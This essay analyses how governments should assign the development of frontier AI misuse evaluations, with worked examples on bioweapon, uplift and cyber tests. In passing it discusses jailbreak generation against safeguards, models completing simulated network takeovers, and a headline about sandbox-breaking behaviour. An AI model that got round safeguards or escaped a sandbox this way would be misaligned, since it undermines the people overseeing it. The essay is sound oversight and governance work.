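The uncertainty grade for radio-frequency devices has a similar problem. Stein and colleagues estimate that the relevant standards run to about 5,000 pages. Their own rule grades anything over 2,000 pages as at least medium, but they grade the uncertainty as low. With both corrections, the correlation is about 0.71. Criticality and public involvement are still clearly associated, but nine cases are limited evidence. They also set some of the cut-offs based on how the same nine cases were distributed, and they acknowledge that the categories are somewhat arbitrary.

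The risk register describes British risks, while eight of the regimes are American, and some of its events are only loosely related to the audit in question. An accident with dangerous goods, for example, is a poor guide to the harm from faulty medical software. The likelihoods also reflect the oversight that already exists. The Cabinet Office's *Civil nuclear accident* entry attributes the very low likelihood of such an accident to the safety procedures that British regulations require. Nuclear power still gets a 3, because a catastrophic impact is enough for that grade. But for an industry with less severe accidents, successful regulation could lower the grade and make the regulation look unnecessary.

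Grades can also change between editions. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials raised the impact of a water supply failure to catastrophic after further analysis. An official who uses the register should therefore record the edition with the grade.

### Why the range for AI settles little

Based on the published averages, advanced AI could rank below power grids or above nuclear plants. Its range on the four criticality factors is even wider, from 1.5 to 3.0, and includes the scores of all nine established regimes. An official using that range could conclude that AI needs as little public auditing as accounting, or more than a nuclear plant.

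Two-thirds of this range comes from harm to outsiders and sensitivity. Each could be anywhere from 1 to 3, which moves the four-factor average by 0.5. Uncertainty and verification cost could each be 2 or 3, which moves the average by only 0.25 each. The grades for harm and sensitivity vary so much because Stein and colleagues treated advanced AI as a single industry, although some audits of AI involve state secrets and others involve none. They also found no AI risk in the register to use as a proxy for harm.

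An official choosing who should develop a single misuse evaluation can narrow the range. According to The Record, the 2023 register contained only five catastrophic scenarios, one of which was a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, with a likelihood of 1–5%. A test of whether a model would help someone carry out such an attack therefore gets a 3 for harm, which narrows the range to between 2.0 and 3.0.

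The official can then find out whether the work requires classified information. If it doesn't, sensitivity is 1 and the average lies between 2.0 and 2.5, the scores for power grids and nuclear plants. If it does, sensitivity is 3 and the average lies between 2.5 and 3.0, at or above the nuclear score. These averages use Stein and colleagues' grades for uncertainty and verification cost, which the official could also refine for the specific test.

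A 3 for harm describes the attack, not how much the model contributes to it. A model might add almost nothing to what an attacker could already do, but that doubt belongs under uncertainty. An official who also lowered the harm grade because of it would count it twice.

### Nuclear plants and power grids

Nuclear plants and power grids both get the top grade for harm to outsiders, because the register classes a nuclear accident and a failure of the national electricity transmission system as catastrophic. Both also get the top grade for sensitivity. Yet American regulators oversee their cyber security differently. At nuclear plants, public bodies collect the evidence together with the plants' own staff, and the public bodies judge it. For power grids, the regulator only develops the standards, and private third parties have a large role in the rest. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that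 regulators have 67 auditing staff per $1bn of cyber-security revenue for nuclear plants and 14 for power grids.

Going by their grades, this would be because power grids have more settled standards and are cheaper to check. That would be an encouraging precedent for AI, because it would mean private auditors can oversee a catastrophic risk once they have clear rules to audit against.

The evidence that grid standards are more settled is weak, however. Stein and colleagues put the relevant standards at about 2,000 pages, which is their boundary between low and medium uncertainty. On their other measure, grid standards look less settled, since 30% of the standards they counted for power grids were still in draft, compared with 23% for nuclear plants. If power grids were graded as medium on uncertainty, their average would be 2.25. Verification cost would then be the only criticality factor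 on which power grids and nuclear plants differed, and Stein and colleagues put a question mark in the table beside their evidence for the grid's grade.

Other differences could explain the contrast just as well. Nuclear generation is far more concentrated, scoring 1,500 on an index that reaches 10,000 for a monopoly, while the electricity industry as a whole scores 211. A public inspectorate can examine a few nuclear operators closely, but would find it much harder to do the same for many power companies. Public attention differs even more. A search for news about cyber-security risks at nuclear plants returned about 43 million results, against 50,000 for power grids. A government may hire nuclear inspectors because voters worry about nuclear power, regardless of the state of the standards.

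The comparison shows that catastrophic harm has not always led governments to do the auditing themselves. It cannot tell us whether the standards made private auditing possible, or whether the private audits are good enough. AI is also closer to nuclear power in that only a few companies build the most advanced models. An AISI could plausibly examine all of those models, so the number of audits gives it less reason to delegate.

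### Counting the state of standards twice

Thurnherr and colleagues score risk uncertainty and standardisation separately, while Stein and colleagues use the state of standards as a proxy for uncertainty. An official who combines Thurnherr's criteria with Stein's proxy will count the state of standards twice.

Suppose the official scores each criterion by how strongly it favours an independent developer and then takes the average. A test for a catastrophic risk of unknown likelihood, with no agreed method, scores 3 each for externality, uncertainty and lack of standardisation, so its average is 3. A committee then publishes a full set of standards, but nobody learns anything new about the risk. If the official uses the state of standards as a proxy for uncertainty, the scores for uncertainty and lack of standardisation both fall to 1, and the average falls to 1.67. If the official scores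 uncertainty on other evidence, it stays at 3 and the average falls only to 2.33, so the proxy doubles the effect of the new standards on the average.

Stein and colleagues graded the uncertainty of AI risk as high because a European committee was discussing 12 requests for AI standards, a record number. Once the committee finishes that work, the grade might fall, even if forecasters' estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outbreak still differ by a factor of 200.

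The length of an industry's standards is an odd measure of uncertainty. Stein and colleagues reason that riskier industries need more standards, and that industries with many known risks probably have more undetected ones too. If so, length partly measures how dangerous an industry is, which the grade for harm already covers. Long standards can also mean that people have studied a hazard for decades. Aviation has about 3,450 pages of standards, and only 8% of its standards are in draft, yet it gets the same medium grade for uncertainty as medical software, where 43% are in draft.

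An official can avoid most of the double-counting by grading uncertainty only on what experts know about the risk, and standardisation only on whether outsiders can repeat the test. The two grades can then differ when they should, as with a biology quiz that is easy to repeat but may not predict what novices can do. Some overlap will remain, because a second team that repeats a laboratory trial shows that outsiders can repeat the test and also adds to what people know about the risk.

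### Who audits, and who audits well

Because Stein and colleagues did not measure how well the regimes work, they had to assume that a regime will be effective if its auditors suit the conditions in the industry. They adapt this idea from the economist Claude Ménard's work on hybrid organisations, such as franchises and alliances between firms, which fall between an open market and a single company. The assumption is a reasonable starting point for research, but because of it, a good match between criticality and public involvement is not evidence that a regime works.

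Aviation fits the pattern well, with high criticality and heavy public involvement, but its regulator delegated too much to Boeing before the two 737 MAX crashes. Aviation's overall ranking does not show this, because the failure concerned which checks the regulator had delegated for one new feature.

Credit ratings also fit the pattern, since they share the lowest criticality score and have the least public involvement. On the averages, light public oversight looks appropriate for this industry. But the low grade for harm comes from the register's entry on a technological failure at a large retail bank, and bad ratings cause a different kind of harm. Before the financial crisis of 2008, agencies gave high ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the firms issuing those securities had chosen and paid the agencies.

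Stein and colleagues' rule about choosing auditors would have given a better warning. They grade uncertainty in credit ratings as medium, so the risk was not well understood and, under the rule, issuers should not have been choosing their own auditors. This is a single case, and it is easy to find a rule that fits a disaster afterwards. Still, the rule has a practical advantage over the average, because averaging lets a low grade on one factor cancel out a high grade on another. Power grids, with two grades of 3 and two of 1, average 2.0, the same as an industry with a medium grade on everything, though an official would probably want to treat the two differently.

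### Weighing the grades openly

Instead of averaging the grades, an official can write down rules that state what each combination requires. For example:

- The AI company may develop the evaluation only if uncertainty is low and standardisation is high. Outsiders must repeat a sample of the work.
- In all other cases, public money pays for a developer that is independent of the company.
- If externality is high and standardisation is low, the AISI builds the evaluation itself or supervises the developer closely, with a right to the complete logs.
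- If uncertainty is high, there must be more than one developer, and they must use different methods.

These rules are only an illustration, and another official could reasonably choose stricter ones. They combine Stein and colleagues' case for independence when the risk is uncertain with Thurnherr and colleagues' case for several developers. They allow the company to develop the test, however large the harm, if the risk is well understood and the method is standardised. Anyone who thinks a catastrophic harm should rule the company out can object to that rule directly, which would be harder if the criteria were combined in a weighted average.

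One example is a test of whether a model would help criminals pose as bank staff in text messages. The official grades harm to outsiders as medium, because victims lose money but in many separate losses. Uncertainty is low, because banks and police have long records of how such frauds work and how much they cost. Standardisation is medium, because the method is documented but nobody outside the original team has repeated it. Under the rules, a single independent developer should build the test with public money.

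The official then changes one grade at a time, by one step, and applies the rules again.

| Grade changed | Who develops the evaluation |
|---|---|
| None | One independent, publicly funded developer |
| Externality: medium to low | No change |
| Externality: medium to high | No change |
| Uncertainty: low to medium | No change |
| Standardisation: medium to low | No change |
| Standardisation: medium to high | The AI company may develop it |

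Only one of the five changes affects the decision. Officials who disagree about how much harm the fraud would cause don't need to settle the question, because the decision is the same at every grade of harm. They would do better to spend their time and money on having a second team repeat the test, since a successful replication could raise standardisation to high and save public money. Uncertainty would have to rise two steps, to high, before the rules required more developers.

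Changing one grade at a time can miss the combined effect of two errors. In the fraud example, raising externality to high or lowering standardisation to low doesn't change the result on its own. If both changes are right, the AISI has to build the test or supervise it closely. An official should therefore change two grades together when they rest on the same doubtful evidence, such as a single report from the team that designed the test. Three criteria with three possible grades each give only 27 combinations, so listing the result for every one is also practical.

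The rules and the grades need to be on record before anyone proposes a developer. Otherwise an official who already favours an organisation can adjust a grade until the rules select it. An official who wants to keep Thurnherr and colleagues' exception for urgent tests should likewise state in advance who can invoke it, what evidence of near-term harm they need, and when the ordinary rules apply again.

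## Three misuse evaluations worked through

In an appendix, Thurnherr and colleagues apply their criteria to three misuse evaluations. In one, evaluators with white-box access try to make a model give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. Another, an uplift study, measures how much a model helps people towards a biological weapon when it supplies only unclassified information. In the third, evaluators with black-box access try to make a model help with a cyberattack.

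The first three rows of the table concern who could develop each evaluation, and the next three concern who should.

| | Weapons-instructions test | Uplift study | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised skill | High | High | Medium |
| Information | Classified | Low sensitivity | Medium sensitivity |
| Special model access | Extensive | None | None |
| Externality | High | High | High |
| Uncertainty | Medium | High | High |
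| Standardisation | Low | Medium | Low |
| Recommended developer | AISIs and related public bodies | Funded third parties, and perhaps AI companies under a mandate to build verifiable tests | Funded third parties, and perhaps AI companies under a mandate to build verifiable tests |

### Which grades separate the cases

Externality is high in all three cases, so another grade must explain why only the weapons-instructions test goes to government. Standardisation can't explain it, because it is low for both that test and the cyber test, which doesn't go to government. The uplift study has a higher standardisation grade than the cyber test but gets the same answer. Thurnherr and colleagues don't mention standardisation in their written explanations of the examples.

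The recommendations do vary with uncertainty, but in an odd direction, because they assign the least uncertain of the three risks to government. High uncertainty may be a reason to pay for several developers. It doesn't follow that a better-understood risk needs a government developer, and Stein and colleagues' framework suggests the opposite.

That leaves the capability criteria, where only the weapons-instructions test needs extensive model access and information that is probably classified. The written explanation relies on both needs, so an AISI gets the work mainly because few others could do it. When only one kind of actor is capable, the suitability criteria can't change the choice. The examples therefore illustrate the first stage of the framework well, but they hardly test externality, uncertainty and standardisation.

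The main text is also less definite about the uplift study than the appendix. According to the main text, the study needs no classified information and little technical skill, so decision-makers can choose a developer based on how urgent the evaluation is and how much they want to prevent the risk. The appendix recommends funding several third parties, but notes that few people are proficient in developing biosecurity evaluations. Grants might eventually train more, but in the short run several teams would compete for the same few experts.

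### Verifiable tests without settled methods

The possible mandate for AI companies covers two areas where standardisation is low or medium. Verifiability depends largely on standardisation, so if a government orders a company to build a verifiable cyber test, the result may not be verifiable.

The mandate makes most sense if it covers only tests that outsiders can check even in an immature field. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark comes close to being such a test. It measures how many of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities a model can find again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports scores of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. With so many items, the margin of error on the higher score is only about 1.4 percentage points either way.

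Because the vulnerabilities are already public, an outsider with the same list could repeat the scoring. But they would need Anthropic's permission to test a model without its safeguards, and they would struggle to show that the vulnerabilities weren't in its training data. Finding known flaws is only a small part of carrying out an attack. A mandate for verifiable tests would push companies towards the evaluations that are easiest to score, and someone else would have to fund the others.

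There are good reasons to spread evaluation work among third parties and companies when methods are only loosely standardised. It still makes sense to try several tests, and a poor test does limited damage if government officials decide which results to trust.

For this to work, officials must understand tests they didn't build, so they need complete logs and staff with skills similar to the test builders'. They also need the power to act on their conclusions. UK AISI does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye points out, and AI companies currently decide for themselves whether a model has crossed their danger thresholds. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called at the end of November 2026 for a law under which government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models and regulators could block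 releases. Such a law would provide the judgement by public officials that the defence depends on.

The same defence creates a difficulty for the weapons-instructions test, because its methods are as unstandardised as those of the cyber test, but a single institute working in secret makes only one attempt. If secrecy rules out third parties, a second team would have to come from elsewhere in government or from an allied country.

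### Weapons instructions: secrets on one side, the model on the other

The weapons-instructions test requires secret information held by governments and access to a model's internals, which the AI company controls. Thurnherr and colleagues describe AISIs as capable of developing the test, but an institute that can't require a company to open its model lacks the access it needs.

The best-documented attempt to bring the two together concerned nuclear weapons. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of US nuclear warheads, began trying to make Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet give out dangerous nuclear information. The work took place in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

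A year later, the two organisations did the reverse. As Anthropic describes it, NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that it could share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It then generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA's examples, ran the classifier on them and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and the two repeated the cycle.

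The classifier is a safeguard, and the artificial prompts are a misuse evaluation of it. An AI company built this evaluation of its own safeguard using government examples, and a government agency checked the answers. This doesn't quite fit any of Thurnherr and colleagues' four arrangements.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying, a far larger share than in real traffic. If the test used 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 80 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%. If one in 1,000 real nuclear conversations were worrying, that rate would produce about 40 false alarms for every real case caught. Anthropic found some false alarms after deployment, when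 news from the Middle East led ordinary users to discuss nuclear weapons. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

This division of labour would be harder to copy for the test in the appendix. NNSA only had to describe what a worrying conversation looks like, but scoring detailed weapons instructions requires knowing whether they would work, and an answer key with that information would be close to a recipe. Officials could still split the work by having company staff or outside specialists do the elicitation and government experts score the answers in private.

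In biology, public bodies have worked both alone and with companies. AISI built its own test suites for risks including chemical and biological misuse, and reported in 2024 that the work had taken thousands of hours. Its approach is close to what Thurnherr and colleagues advise. In the United States, CAISI, a government institute, worked with Anthropic on red teaming, in which experts try to break a system's defences, as part of the biological testing of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic published the result in the model's system card, which also covers a virology uplift trial and other expert red teaming.

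The suitability grade of medium for uncertainty now looks too low. Anthropic's CB-2 label covers capabilities relating to the synthesis of novel chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026 the company judged that Mythos 5 had not reached that level, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This is some evidence that trained people might try, though not that the model would have made the difference. Expert teams are also hard to study, so a grade of high is easier to defend.

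### Biological uplift: independent trials and company verdicts

The novice trial in Massachusetts is close to what Thurnherr and colleagues had in mind, because an independent third party developed it. But the paper was wrong to assume that such a study would be relatively cheap. At the trial's reported cost of $1.9m, three studies of the same size would cost $5.7m, more than half of CAISSI's annual budget. The claim that the method needs no special model access is also only partly right. A third party can design the study without it, but the participants in Massachusetts used models without safety classifiers, and the public can't normally get such models.

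Anthropic has also run uplift trials. *CB Threat Models*, a set of unofficial notes on its testing, describes trials in which PhD biologists without weapons expertise attempted tasks with and without a model. In one trial, about a catastrophic scenario, no participant produced a plan that expert graders judged both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable. The notes also mention a test, developed with Dyno Therapeutics, that compares models with top human performers at predicting what a biological sequence does. These trials complement the Massachusetts evidence on novices, but Anthropic had a stake in the result.

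Anthropic also judges the results. It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which relate to the synthesis of known weapons, but not CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations. The model had not improved on several weaknesses that limited its ability to replace scarce human expertise and that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2.

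A reader can follow this reasoning but can't recalculate the verdict, because there is no rule for how many weaknesses are enough or how serious they must be. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Anyone comparing verdicts on two models needs to check that Anthropic applied the same version of the threshold to both.

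The same report also disclosed that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and the company downgraded a verdict it had reached in February, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even a well-designed, carefully replicated test of a classifier can't detect that someone has left it switched off, so verifying a company's claim about its safeguards involves checking both the test and how the company uses them. The public learned of the gap from Anthropic, which is to the company's credit but also shows how much outsiders depend on the company for such information.

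None of this changes the suitability grades, and the advice about development is still sound, but the public judging that makes it safe to follow was missing in 2026.

### Cyber attacks: a government range with a contractor's help

UK AISI's best-known cyber evaluation is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. A model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

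The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement from the earlier Mythos Preview, which finished in 3. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence that it was stronger because no model had finished that range before.

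For an attacker who can keep trying, even a 30% success rate is high. Five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). But in a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders. The range had no active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

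Thurnherr and colleagues would have had third parties develop a cyber test like this. AISI writes that it built the range, but *Cyber Ranges for AI*, by the security firm SpecterOps, quotes AISI thanking the firm for its expertise in "designing and building the cyber ranges". AISI therefore appears to have developed the range with a contractor. SpecterOps describes itself as neutral, but it also markets its ranges to AI companies, so an institute that hires such a firm should ask which of those companies are its clients. AISI has also tried a more open arrangement, offering outsiders a bounty for new evaluations and scaffolding in November 2024, according to its blog.

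The range also differs from the test in the appendix because it measures what a model can do when it cooperates, whereas an adversarial test usually involves getting round a model's refusals and filters. In February 2026, UK AISI also published an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many different requests. The range's standardisation is arguably medium because anyone with a copy can count completed steps, but standardisation is low for attacks on safeguards, which still depend heavily on the attackers' ingenuity.

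A single institute increasingly struggles to keep cyber tests hard enough. UK AISI's separate set of shorter tasks had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI capped each task at 2.5 million tokens because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a trend. It accepts that the cap understates what the models can do and is developing harder ranges with active defences. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend having more outside developers, which would help provided they build different tests.

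OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra used a harder standard than either range. OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A perfect score on an undefended network could not have shown that ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026, after internal evaluations, that it could not rule out this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the designation after further tests. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, having said that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features.

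OpenAI ran those evaluations and interpreted the results itself. Its verdict is easier to believe than a reassuring one would have been, because it committed the company to stronger safeguards and a slower release. The verdict wasn't entirely against the company's interests, since, as Leicht warns, dangerous skills can also help to market a model. Still, a government with few evaluators would do well to focus them on models that a company places just below its own threshold, because a lenient test benefits the company most there.

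After the incidents of summer 2026, few people would doubt that models can attack real systems. But it is still unclear how well they would do against strong defences and how much harm would follow, so the uncertainty grade for cyber misuse should stay high for now.

### Changing one grade

An official can test how robust each answer is by changing one grade. The table below starts from Thurnherr and colleagues' grades and applies the illustrative rules from the previous section. Under those rules, an AISI must build the test or supervise it closely when externality is high and standardisation is low, and several developers are required when uncertainty is high. The table also assumes that only government teams can work with classified material.

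| Evaluation | Grade changed | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons instructions | Uncertainty: medium to high | No, but government needs a second team |
| Weapons instructions | Information: classified to shareable | Yes; outside specialists can build it under close AISI supervision |
| Uplift study | Uncertainty: high to medium | No, but one third party is enough |
| Uplift study | Standardisation: medium to low | Yes; an AISI must build it or supervise closely |
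| Cyber test | Uncertainty: high to medium | No, but one developer is enough |
| Cyber test | Standardisation: low to medium | Yes; third parties can work without close supervision |

Changing the uncertainty grade affects only the number of developers. The grade for the information's sensitivity determines whether outsiders can do the weapons-instructions test at all. Governments partly control that sensitivity grade, since NNSA chose to write a list it could share.

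The rules differ from Thurnherr and colleagues' advice on standardisation. In the appendix, the uplift study and the cyber test get the same answer despite their different grades, so an official following those examples would not expect a change from medium to low standardisation to matter. It matters under the rules because a funder can't easily tell when a third party has skimped on a loosely defined test. An official who trusts grant recipients more could drop this rule and reach the paper's answer for the cyber test.

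Anyone who keeps the rule could help settle the grade by having a second team run the same model on a copy of the range with the same token budget. This would take more attempts than UK AISI used, because with ten attempts each, chance alone could put two teams' success rates about 40 percentage points apart. A hundred attempts each would narrow that gap to about 13 points, but each team could then need 10 billion tokens, at up to 100 million per attempt.

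## Assigning the work and checking the choice

Choosing a developer is only useful if somebody also provides what that developer lacks. An AISI needs enough staff and dependable access to models. Third-party evaluators need income that doesn't come directly from the companies they test, and an AI company that builds its own evaluation needs outsiders to check it. An institute that hires contractors needs in-house experts who can judge their work.

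### How many people an AISI needs

In early 2024 Stein and colleagues made two rough estimates of the staff that public bodies would need to audit advanced AI. One applied the number of auditing staff per dollar of revenue in other American industries to the US AI industry, which they valued at $25bn. The rate for nuclear cyber security implied 1,250 to 2,000 people, the rate for aviation 600 to 900, and the rate for medical devices 100 to 200. They concluded that a jurisdiction as large as the US would need hundreds of people if AI audits remained highly critical. They acknowledge that revenue is a crude guide. If it quadrupled, these figures would too, even if there were no more models to test.

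Their other estimate adds up the staff needed for each task in auditing one new model. Running automated benchmarks would take one to three people one week. A demanding test, such as having weapons experts probe a model for dangerous knowledge, would take 10 to 100 people one month, and judging all the evidence on the model would take another 3 to 20 people one month. These forecasts were for one to three years ahead, assuming high criticality. The upper end is doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper they expect a single threat to need no more than a dozen auditors.

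An institute would need between 28 and 267 people working full-time to run three demanding tests on each of ten models a year and judge the results. Developing new tests would take additional people.

UK AISI said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, which is well inside the range. Its American counterpart at NIST has a budget of $10m, enough for about 40 people if each cost $250,000 a year, including computing. That would cover the low estimate with about a dozen people left to develop tests, but fall far short of the high one.

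Understaffing matters more when the law sets a deadline. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress in November 2026, would require companies to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk, the agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, which could be extended by another 30, and the company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing it. But the company could release the model anyway if the government missed the deadline. An agency with too few evaluators would therefore let models through untested, and the public might assume that it had approved them.

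Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms, with contracts agreed in advance, so that a public body can add staff quickly when several models need testing at once. The pool would help more with running tests than with developing them, because a new test takes longer to build than a temporary appointment usually lasts.

### When a suitable evaluator loses access

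In September 2026 UK AISI had the staff to test new models but could not get all of them. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute, which had taken part in all the company's earlier pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute. An official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said the US wanted time to review the models and secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners.

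The White House then reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is short by government standards, but both companies had launched new models on 22 September, and any test the institute ran after access returned was too late to affect those releases.

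The institute lost capability, the first stage of Thurnherr and colleagues' framework, because of a decision in another country. Its suitability had not changed. It was as independent and expert in late September as in August, and its staff had the same clearances. An official who checked the institute's access only once, in the summer, would have relied on it for work it could no longer do.

It therefore makes sense to name a fallback when assigning the work. Development can often continue without the newest model, and Stein and colleagues advise evaluators to build tests on open models and transfer them to closed ones later. A fallback for running the test is harder to find. UK AISI could send its test to its American counterpart and receive the results, but this would work well only for a standardised test, because the British designers couldn't watch how the Americans elicited the model's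 abilities.

A legal right of access to models would also help. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, lists the lack of such a right among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when UK AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee would keep UK AISI separate from a new regulator. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes the proposed roles: ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator could delay or prohibit a release.

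However, a British law would have limited force over firms based abroad, and the committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are in the US and China. The American government can also stop a willing company from cooperating. In June 2026 it temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites anonymous sources who said that, by August, officials were deciding which organisations could join the companies' restricted-access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary. A foreign evaluator may therefore need permission from both the company and Washington.

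### Who controls the design and who controls the equipment

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* draws a useful distinction for describing this kind of dependence. Design authority is control over what a test measures and how evaluators score it, while infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, money and model access the test needs. The paper applies this distinction to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025.

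Three of the projects had African designers but ran their tests on models and computing that others controlled, and the paper rates their independence as partial. Only two projects reached high independence, a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African study of sentiment in text, and both controlled their infrastructure as well as their design. This result is partly true by definition, because the paper counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. But control of infrastructure still matters in practice, since a team can do little with even an excellent test if a provider withdraws the model.

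UK AISI was in much the same position in September, with full control over its tests but none over some of the models. More money may not fix this. The British government's November budget included another £120m for the institute and £165m for a separate programme on AI and biosecurity. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the second programme up to £200m in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by an industry association. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* would count such credits as only partial control, because a provider can usually withdraw them. Before relying on the credits, the government should make sure that the companies would not withdraw them after an unwelcome result.

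Most governments have less control than Britain's. In a joint test of AI agents in July 2025, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. The lead institutes ran the tasks and scored the answers with their own tools, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A model that helps criminals write convincing messages in Kiswahili would mostly harm people in East Africa, but Kenya, the network's only member from that region, has no documented means of repeating the test on later models.

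The paper found no record of Canada running models in these exercises either, so lack of money is not the whole explanation. The paper recommends giving every participant direct access to the models and letting each lead at least one part of the work. In December 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered other countries the use of UK AISI's expertise, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. This could protect people whose governments cannot test models, but it would also make them rely on an institute whose access to models depends on American companies and American permission.

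If a risk could cause serious harm to outsiders, an official should check which countries would suffer it and whether any evaluator acting for them can run the test. The answer may justify adding a duty to share results to the assignment, even if it doesn't change who develops the evaluation.

### Paying and accrediting third parties

A third-party evaluator paid by a public body doesn't need to please the company it evaluates, and the money need not all come from taxpayers. Stein and colleagues propose a mix of public money and industry fees. Companies could pay into a central fund, and a public body could use it to hire and pay the evaluators, much as the reformed system in Gujarat did. If ten trials a year each cost as much as the Massachusetts novice trial, the total would be $19m, or about $3.2m per company when split equally among six companies.

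A fund doesn't remove evaluators' other ties to AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring evaluators to disclose financial relationships and imposing waiting periods on staff who move between auditors and AI companies. It also recommends standard contract terms, so that a company can't choose an evaluator for its easy terms. It proposes that governments and AI companies protect good-faith testers who follow established practice from legal action.

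Someone also has to decide which evaluators are qualified to receive the money. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with several tiers and specialities, which a non-profit body would oversee and could revoke. They base this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. For Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them.

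An accreditor can easily check an evaluator's finances, security and staff qualifications, but it has much less evidence for judging an improvised attack on a model's safeguards. Early accreditation should therefore focus on independence and containment, which a small new evaluator can demonstrate as well as an established one. Requirements such as a long record of contracts would exclude newcomers without showing that anyone's tests work.

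Payment and accreditation still don't give an evaluator access to models. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that an AISI broker access on the evaluator's behalf, but this works only if the AISI has some bargaining power. UK AISI briefly lacked that power even when seeking access for itself.

### Levels of assurance for a company's claims

When an AI company develops its own evaluation, it should at least disclose its method and have outsiders repeat some of the work. Stein and colleagues add that the company should commit in advance to what it will do at each level of result. Otherwise, it can decide what counts as a bad score after seeing the results.

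Outside checks vary greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit justifies. As the level rises, auditors verify more of the company's information themselves instead of taking it on trust, and they move from assessing mostly one system to examining the whole company.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI.
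- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

No audit available in 2026 can therefore rule out a company deceiving its auditors. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for its contractors. An audit of the company's practices, such as one at AAL-2, might have found this gap, but only if the auditors had thought to look at contractors' traffic.

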